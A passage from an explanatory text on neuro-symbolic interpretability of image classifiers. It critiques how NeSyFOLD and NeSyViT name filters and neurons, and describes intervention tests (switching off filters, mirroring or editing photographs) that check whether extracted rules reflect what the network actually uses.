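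NeSyFOLD automates the naming with photographs in which people have labelled every object. It takes the ten photographs that activate a filter most strongly and measures how much of the filter's highlighted area each object fills. Padalkar and colleagues call this measure intersection over union, but their formula divides by the highlighted area alone, which favours large objects.

Suppose a filter detects lamps, and its highlight covers 100 pixels, of which 30 show a lamp and 70 show the wall behind it. The formula gives the wall 0.70 and the lamp 0.30, so the filter is named "wall". If the lamp covers 30 pixels in total and the wall covers 2,000, true intersection over union gives the lamp 0.30 and the wall 0.03.

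The program can give a filter several names if their scores are close. Padalkar and colleagues checked by hand whether the filters matched their names on test images, and found that matches were more common when the program allowed more names. But they counted a match if any one of the names fitted, so a filter with more names was more likely to match.

NeSyViT shows how much a wrong name can mislead. Its three rules for rooms are:

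1. If there is a bed, output "bedroom".
2. Otherwise, if there is no water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range, output "bathroom".
3. Otherwise, if there is a refrigerator, output "kitchen".

The heatmaps show that the "bed" neuron responds to beds, but the other two respond to mixtures of features. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some of the names can be misleading. There is little reason to think that the model would miss a kitchen whose refrigerator is out of view, although the third rule, taken literally, implies that it would.

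They suggest using a multimodal language model to name the neurons. That would save labour and might produce better names, but the model can't find a single correct name for a neuron with several meanings. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that such neurons are common because networks represent more features than they have neurons.

A unit may also seem relevant by chance, and naming it would then be wasted effort. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) presents a statistical test for whether a group of units carries information about the correct answer that the rest of the layer does not. The test limits the risk of false discoveries when a researcher tests many groups, but its main application so far is to DNA rather than photographs.

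### Testing a rule by intervention

Even with correct names and perfect fidelity, the rules may not describe how a network reaches its decisions. If every bathroom in the test images has a bathtub and no bedroom does, the rules "bathroom if there is a bathtub" and "bathroom if there is no bed" may give the same outputs on every image, in which case fidelity can't show whether the network uses one, both or neither.

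One of the rules that Finzel and colleagues extracted for photographs of faces relied on an artifact at the border of a picture, so they prevented Aleph from using the artifact. Aleph then found other rules that matched the network just as well on every image except the one with the artifact. At most one of the two rule sets can completely describe how the network works, but their fidelity is almost the same.

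An experimenter can test whether the network uses a concept by switching off the corresponding unit, making the same change in the rules, and comparing the two outputs. Suppose the rules and the network agree on 100 street pictures, but switching off the crowd filter changes the rules' output on 80 and the network's on only 10. The two now agree on at most 30 pictures, so the rules depend on crowds far more than the network does.

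In a version of this test, Finzel and colleagues first switched off the filters that contributed little, then also those that appeared in the rules, and measured the network's F1 score each time.

| Task | Fidelity | Concepts in rules | F1, minor filters off | F1, rule filters off too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or scrambled faces | 98.6% | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Women's or men's faces | 100% | 10 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
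| Teapots or vases | 99.7% | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | 100% | 6 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

Fidelity is nearly the same for all four tasks, but the effect of the intervention is very different. The network that detects scrambled faces relies on at least some of the concepts in its rules. The teapot network classifies every photograph correctly without any of the concepts in its rules, such as the spout and the handle, so those rules leave out evidence that is enough for the right answer.

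The teapot network may still use spouts when they are available but have enough other evidence to recognize a teapot without them. This is the same saturation problem that affects occlusion. The large effect for scrambled faces is also hard to interpret exactly, because the researchers switched off 44 rule concepts for faces and only ten for teapots. A control that switched off the same number of other strongly contributing filters would show whether the filters in the rules are special.

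Switching off filters tests the concepts but not the relations between them. To test a relation in the teapot example, one could mirror the photographs, which moves a spout from the right of the handle to the left. If the rules then give "vase" for many pictures that the network still classifies as teapots, the network doesn't depend on which side of the handle the spout is on.

Editing the photograph can also test whether a concept is named correctly. If painting out the crowd in a street scene leaves the "crowd" filter active, the filter is probably responding to something else. If the edit deactivates the filter but the network still outputs "street", the name may be right, but the crowd wasn't necessary for that prediction. Padalkar and Gupta mention a 2025 system, VisionLogic, that uses causal tests of this general kind to link neurons to visual concepts.
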